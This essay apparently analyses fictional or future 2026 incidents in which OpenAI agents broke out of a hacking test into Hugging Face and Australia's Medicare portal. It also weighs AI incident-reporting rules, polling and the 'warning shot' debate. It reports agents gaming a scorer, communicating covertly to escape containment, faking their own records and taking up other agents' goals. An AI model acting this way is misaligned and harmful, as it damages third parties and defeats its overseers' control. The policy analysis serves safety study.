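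Gomez and colleagues suggest two other mechanisms for harm that builds up over many small events. One is to assess incidents together if they have the same root cause, as EU rules already require of banks when their computer systems fail. The other is to agree on a normal level of harm and require a report when the level rises well above it. Suppose 0.15% of a chatbot's users show signs of suicidal planning in a normal week, and the share rises to 0.20% and stays there for a month. With 800 million weekly users, that is 400,000 more people. The developer would have to report the increase without first proving that its chatbot had caused it.

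Developers would first have to measure the same thing. OpenAI publishes estimates of psychosis, mania and suicidal planning, while Anthropic has studied what it calls "disempowerment potential", which it found in severe form in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. A rule based on changes would also miss a chatbot that had been harming people at a steady rate from the start.

Sidhu and colleagues describe a proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, to make companies report every incident and near miss, however minor. The argument for this is that small failures can reveal a pattern before a large one happens. According to Gomez and colleagues, no binding AI rule anywhere requires reports of near misses.

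Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting processes are not good enough to explain incidents involving agents. To find out why an agent broke into a website, an investigator would want the agent's instructions, the tools it could use and a log of what it did. The European Commission's draft reporting template starts with simple questions, such as what went wrong, and leaves the root cause for a final report. That seems sensible, provided the developer must keep the logs in the meantime.

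### Reports in confidence

A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can report it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, and keeps the reports confidential. Pilots can describe their own mistakes fairly freely because NASA can't fine them or take away their licences. Bommasani and colleagues cite the system as an example for AI. They recommend requiring developers to report some events, letting users report others voluntarily, and allowing agencies to share anonymous findings with the rest of the industry.

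Such a system might have been useful for AI in the spring of 2026. If an OpenAI engineer had reported in May that agents were leaving each other notes in a package store and using it to reach the internet, the agency could have warned other developers to check their own package stores without naming the company.

During an assessment in February and March 2026, companies anonymously shared two incidents with METR. METR warns that there may be much worse incidents that companies did not catch or report.

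Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and a few details about a test could identify the company. The agency would have to leave out those details, which may be the ones that other developers most need.

### Too many reports, lawsuits and leaks

The most common objection to a broad reporting duty is that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle. Bommasani and colleagues warn that trivial cases have overwhelmed other reporting systems, and recommend starting with a short list of harms and extending it later. They cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the American cybersecurity agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably exceed this.

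If a law required a report of every near miss by an AI agent, a billion responses could produce up to 100,000 reports, even at the low rate at which Anthropic found Claude Mythos Preview getting around restrictions. Most would concern incidents no more serious than using a link-shortening service. A regulator could ask for a monthly total of the minor cases and a full report only when an agent reaches someone else's computer.

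Underreporting is just as likely. Bommasani and colleagues note that doctors and others often fail to report bad reactions to vaccines even when the law requires it. AI developers have stronger reasons to stay silent, since a company that reports a death to a regulator may later have the report used against it in a lawsuit.

Aviation encourages people to report their mistakes by offering them some protection from punishment. Similar protection for AI companies could go too far, for example if OpenAI could keep a family from seeing their son's conversations by sending them to a regulator first. A law could instead stop courts from treating a report as an admission of fault, while keeping the underlying logs and conversations available as evidence. That would give companies less reason to hide an incident without taking away anything victims have now.

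The security objection deserves the most care, because a good report on a break-in may explain how to repeat it. If OpenAI had published the details of the Medicare flaw in August, before Services Australia knew about it, anyone could have tried the same attack. A government office that collected hundreds of such reports would also be an attractive target for spies.

Bommasani and colleagues propose letting companies publish general information about a danger but send the details of a particular flaw first to whoever can fix it. For the Medicare breach, this would have meant a private message to Services Australia within a day or two, a confidential report to a regulator soon afterwards, and a public account once the agency had fixed the flaw.

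## How the public and governments took the 2026 incidents

By the end of September 2026, the public had heard that OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal. The incidents had been detected, attributed, traced and disclosed, though some of these steps came late. They would count as warning shots only if people also understood the news and became markedly more worried about AI.

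### What people thought the intrusion meant

OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face intrusion changed within five weeks. Its first statement, quoted in Torment Nexus' *Should we be worried about the Hugging Face hack?*, described models "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", which made the attack sound like the result of trying too hard. On 26 August OpenAI called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It blamed four patterns: cheating to score well, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals.

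OpenAI also called the incident a warning shot for itself and for the world. Fortune (2026) had used the phrase on 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted its role. A warning to the world implies that other developers have the same problem. That implication is convenient for OpenAI, but Anthropic had already found break-ins by its own models when OpenAI made the statement.

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agents had cheated to complete a task OpenAI had given them. He did not think they had gone rogue. The details of the task support him, since OpenAI had asked for working attacks and switched off some safeguards, and the agents chose Hugging Face because they thought it held something that would help them pass. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents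 mainly wanted to fool the scorer, which also fits. Woodward's account explains less well why some agents took up goals from other agents' messages, since nobody at OpenAI had set those goals.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was willing to call the agents rogue because hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the test. He did not mean that they had developed malicious goals. He and Woodward agree on most of the facts and differ mainly over whether "rogue" describes an agent's motives or how far its behaviour departs from what its developer wanted.

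Other specialists saw a security lapse. Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, said that companies had run such tests for years, but models had become capable enough for a failed test to damage real systems. He thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world entirely. Stephen Casper of Harvard noticed that OpenAI had recently announced monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions, and inferred that the company had lacked it before. After the August report, Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep argued that people had lowered the guardrails and decided to carry on after the warning signs. The advice on 27 June to let a test run continue supports his criticism.

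Some people saw the incident as evidence of a more fundamental danger. A Common Dreams article connects it with fears of a superintelligent AI escaping human control and quotes the researcher Theo Bearman, who called it a "quintessential warning shot". Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* describes Roon, an OpenAI researcher with a large following on Twitter, as "spooked". The evidence for this danger is that hundreds of agents worked together to get around restrictions, and some faked parts of their own records, without any person directing them. The transcripts don't show agents seeking power for its own sake, so the fear of a takeover depends on what more capable models with the same habits would do.

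These readings can all be partly true, but the practical disagreement is over whether better containment would solve the problem. If the agents got out because OpenAI built a poor sandbox, a good one should hold the next model too. The other possibility is that agents will find new ways out as they improve, so each sandbox will work only until a more capable model arrives. The agents were back on the internet about 47 hours after OpenAI's repair in July, which favours the view that better sandboxes won't hold for long, though OpenAI had repaired the server without realising that the agents were cooperating.

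### What companies did

OpenAI suspended all training and use of the main research model on 25 July. On 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026), it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards models for completing tasks. It also began building exercises that reward agents for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken, and teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

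A second pause is better evidence that OpenAI had changed. *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. In June, staff had advised that the test could go on even though they knew agents were using a server as a route into the network. But by September OpenAI was also under pressure over the German wiki and RubyGems, so it may have been protecting its reputation as well as responding to the danger.

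Anthropic also reacted to the Hugging Face incident, although it was not Anthropic's own. Without the publicity, the company might not have begun the search that uncovered Claude's break-ins, and some of the victims might never have heard from it.

The intrusion also tested OpenAI's existing commitment, in its safety policy, to halt further development of a model with "critical" abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. One sign of such abilities is that a model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Platformer asked OpenAI whether the July models qualified and got no answer. OpenAI could argue that one company's servers are not "many" critical systems, and the commitment is less useful if the developer can dispute whether an event has triggered it.

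Platformer also credits the incident with leading to the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that the chipmaker Nvidia launched. Nvidia sells chips for AI and has little interest in a backlash against AI development, so the alliance is a sign that the intrusion worried the industry about security, not that it turned the industry against building more powerful models.

### What governments did

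The most direct official reactions cited specific incidents. The blog post *What Makes a Warning Shot?* says that a group of US state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 3 August about reported "red flags" inside the company before the July intrusion, including an agent that had left instructions for future versions of itself. In Australia, the Medicare breach led to a taskforce and a review, and Information Age reports that it gave the government "more fuel" to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The word "more" suggests that the government already had some interest in such a law. A new AI regulator was announced only 47 days after the prime minister announced the breach, which suggests that this idea also predated the breach.

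The incidents are harder to connect with national policy in the United States. President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). The accord is voluntary. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors might have asked difficult questions about the June alert, but that doesn't show that the alert or the intrusion led to the accord.

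Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI by early December, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator that could block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That clause fits the 2026 incidents well, since Hugging Face and Services Australia were both such third parties. But legislators had other reasons to act, including fears about jobs and public calls by AI companies' leaders for slower development. A proposal's date and contents can show that an incident may have prompted it, but evidence that it did would have to come from its sponsors' statements or drafting history.

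Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he thinks a slowdown would give China an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The incidents do not seem to have changed his mind, and a voluntary accord on audits is compatible with his position.

### What the polls measured

Pollsters were asking Americans about AI long before July 2026, but they rarely asked the same question shortly before and shortly after the intrusion.

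| What pollsters asked about | Before the disclosure on 21 July 2026 | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives (Quinnipiac) | More harm: 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September |
| Whether AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | Below 39% in every poll since March | 36% in August, 39% in September |
| Whether AI is developing too fast | 59% in January (Fox News) | 64% in October (AP-NORC) |

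Quinnipiac's question is the best of these for comparing opinion before and after the incidents, because the same pollster asked it before and after July. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported an 11-point rise in the year before March 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the September figure as little changed since March. Almost all of the change in opinion on this question therefore came before the agent incidents became public.

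But the question may be a poor measure of how people reacted to the incidents, because an attack on a software company need not change what anyone expects from AI in daily life. In March, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Someone who expected this could already have answered "more harm" without having heard of an AI agent.

Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a three-point rise between August and September, which could be chance. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points. If August's poll was about as precise, the margin of error for the difference between the two is √(3² + 3²), or about four points. September's reading was also the highest since the series began in March, which makes a real rise more believable than it would be from the August comparison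 alone.

The apparent rise in the share of people who think AI is developing too fast is less reliable. The January figure comes from a Fox News poll of voters, cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In that poll, 33% thought AI was moving at the right pace and 6% thought it was moving too slowly. AP-NORC surveyed adults in October and found 27% and 8%. Differences in question wording or in who was surveyed could produce a five-point gap even if nobody had changed their mind.

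Comparisons over longer periods can't show how much of a change in opinion came from the summer of 2026. In a yearly survey by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly four in ten Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% the year before (Semafor). The rise followed two years of improving attitudes (Gallup, 2026).

YouGov's figures on whether Americans fear that AI will end humanity are three years apart. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. Both groups could read about the same incidents, so the incidents alone can't explain why only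 liberals became more worried.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, taken after the incidents were public, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Even after a summer of news about agents that attacked without being ordered to, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about autonomous agents. Without spring results for the same question, we can't tell whether the 33% had grown.

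High concern about AI also does not mean that people will vote on it. The Argument published a discussion before July in which Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI a more pressing issue for the public. The discussion compared this with abortion in the United States, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. The 2026 polls may similarly fail to show how much AI would affect votes, because respondents can agree that AI needs guardrails without giving anything up.

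### Who was able to understand the warning

A year before the intrusion, Holly Elmore argued in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that a disaster does not become a warning by itself. People must already know that such an event would confirm that AI is dangerous, they must recognise it quickly, and it must point to something they can do next. The release of ChatGPT met all three conditions for Elmore. She had studied how hard language was for computers, so a machine that could hold a conversation convinced her that AI would surpass people in her lifetime. Within months she left her job and founded PauseAI US, while millions of other people used the same chatbot for everyday tasks such as finding recipes.

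Reactions to the intrusion partly support her view. The security specialists quoted in July mostly saw a containment problem, whereas Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, stressed how far the agents had gone beyond what OpenAI intended. The response of OpenAI's own staff is stronger evidence. A team there saw agents using a message board in May and had more information than any outsider, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand the board's significance in July.

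*What Makes a Warning Shot?* treats the intrusion as less unexpected than the public's surprise at it. It cites the earlier attack on the water utility near Monterrey, in which Claude identified a possible route to the control equipment without being asked. People who followed that case had already been warned, but few others seem to have noticed it.

Australia is a partial counterexample. Ministers were angry that a foreign company's software had broken into a government website and that the company had taken months to tell them. They didn't need a theory of misaligned AI to object, because they could treat the incident as a cyberattack followed by a late notification. That view also shaped the remedy they promised, a regulator and a duty to report hacks. A duty to report addresses the delay, but does little about why an agent asked to research medical spending would break into a server.

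Elmore's argument is hard to disprove, because one can always say that the people who acted were prepared and the others were not. A fair test would survey the same people about AI before and after an incident. If Elmore is right, those who already had some idea of how AI could escape control should change their views or behaviour most. The difference between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's polls is suggestive, but political loyalty could also produce it.

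### Waiting for a warning, or preparing for one

MIRI's researchers think it is unwise to wait for an event that makes everyone take AI seriously. *Will there be warning shots?* compares AI with the COVID-19 pandemic. Some biosecurity experts had long worried about laboratory leaks and research that makes viruses deadlier or more contagious. The pandemic drew worldwide attention to the risk, yet in August 2025 that research was still largely unrestricted. If millions of deaths and a possible laboratory origin did not lead governments to restrict the research, a smaller AI accident may prompt even less action.

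On the same page, MIRI predicts that an accident could lead people to the wrong conclusion. An AI that caused a clumsy, survivable disaster would be far less capable than the superintelligence MIRI fears, so companies could say that the answer was a smarter model, or a better defensive one. MIRI also doubts that companies can learn from their failures as NASA did in 1967, when engineers investigated the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 and redesigned the spacecraft. It says AI developers retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong.

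The response to the 2026 incidents was more than the "collective shrug" that MIRI saw after earlier warning signs. OpenAI suspended a model and twice paused some of its work, and Australia's government promised new rules. Anthropic also looked for a cause by experimenting with broken practice tasks, but found only a partial explanation. Nearly all the responses so far, however, concern monitoring, containment, auditing and reporting. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, and none has. People can therefore reasonably disagree about whether 2026 was a success, depending on whether they think the right answer is better monitoring or a halt.

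Another view is that warnings do change policy if somebody has prepared it beforehand. In a comment on Elmore's essay, Stefan Torges connects warning shots with political science research on "critical junctures", when a shock makes rapid change possible after a long period of stability. Torges thinks the release of ChatGPT was such a shock, because it set off a burst of policymaking, though not much of it lasted. Another commenter, Agustín Covarrubias, adds that public policy researchers call these events "focusing events". Torges is unsure what the preparation should look like.

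Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of a clear warning in time to prevent something worse. Governments respond well to it 60% of the time if they have a suitable policy ready, and 10% of the time if they don't. Preparation then raises the chance of both a warning and a good response from 5% (0.5 × 0.1) to 30% (0.5 × 0.6), which is a strong reason to draft laws early. There is still a 50% chance that no such warning comes, and then the prepared policy helps only if governments adopt it anyway. Elmore, MIRI and Torges could all accept this arithmetic, but they would disagree about how likely a timely warning is and whether governments can be persuaded without one.

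### When near misses reassure people

Gwern's *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* explains why an alarming event may leave people less afraid. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened users. It could not carry out its threats, so many people online treated it as a joke, and Microsoft patched it. Gwern sees the same reasoning in people who conclude from the Cold War's near misses that nuclear war was never likely, since no city was bombed. After a fatal accident, investigators often find that staff had learned to ignore earlier warnings because nothing bad had followed. Safety researchers call this the normalisation of deviance.

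A near miss should reassure people more if a safeguard prevented the harm as its designers intended, because that is some evidence that the safeguard will work again. In the best-known cases of 2026, no developer's safeguard is known to have limited the harm. Hobbhahn thought OpenAI was lucky that its agents hit another AI company and not ordinary people. The Medicare portal held little sensitive data, and a website's spam filter caught Claude's false police tip. The small amount of damage in these cases is therefore weak evidence of how the next one will end.

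There is some evidence that OpenAI staff had begun to treat AI misconduct as normal before July. Staff running a test of hacking ability may have come to see hacking outside the test's limits as ordinary. OpenAI's reason for keeping quiet about the German wiki also suggests normalisation, since it described the activity as one more example of misalignment. Once a company has a standard category for a kind of misconduct, each new case can seem less urgent. The second pause, over an event much smaller than the July intrusion, suggests that OpenAI was taking such incidents more seriously by late September.

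On the measures that pollsters repeated, public concern did not fall as the cases accumulated between July and October. This is mild evidence against normalisation, but three months is a short time, and the polls did not measure reactions to each new incident. News coverage of the nineteenth case on OpenAI's list will probably alarm readers less than coverage of the first. A decline in alarm may not matter to engineers, since aviation investigators study minor failures every week without any public alarm, but it would matter to a legislator who is relying on the next incident to win voters' support for a costly law.
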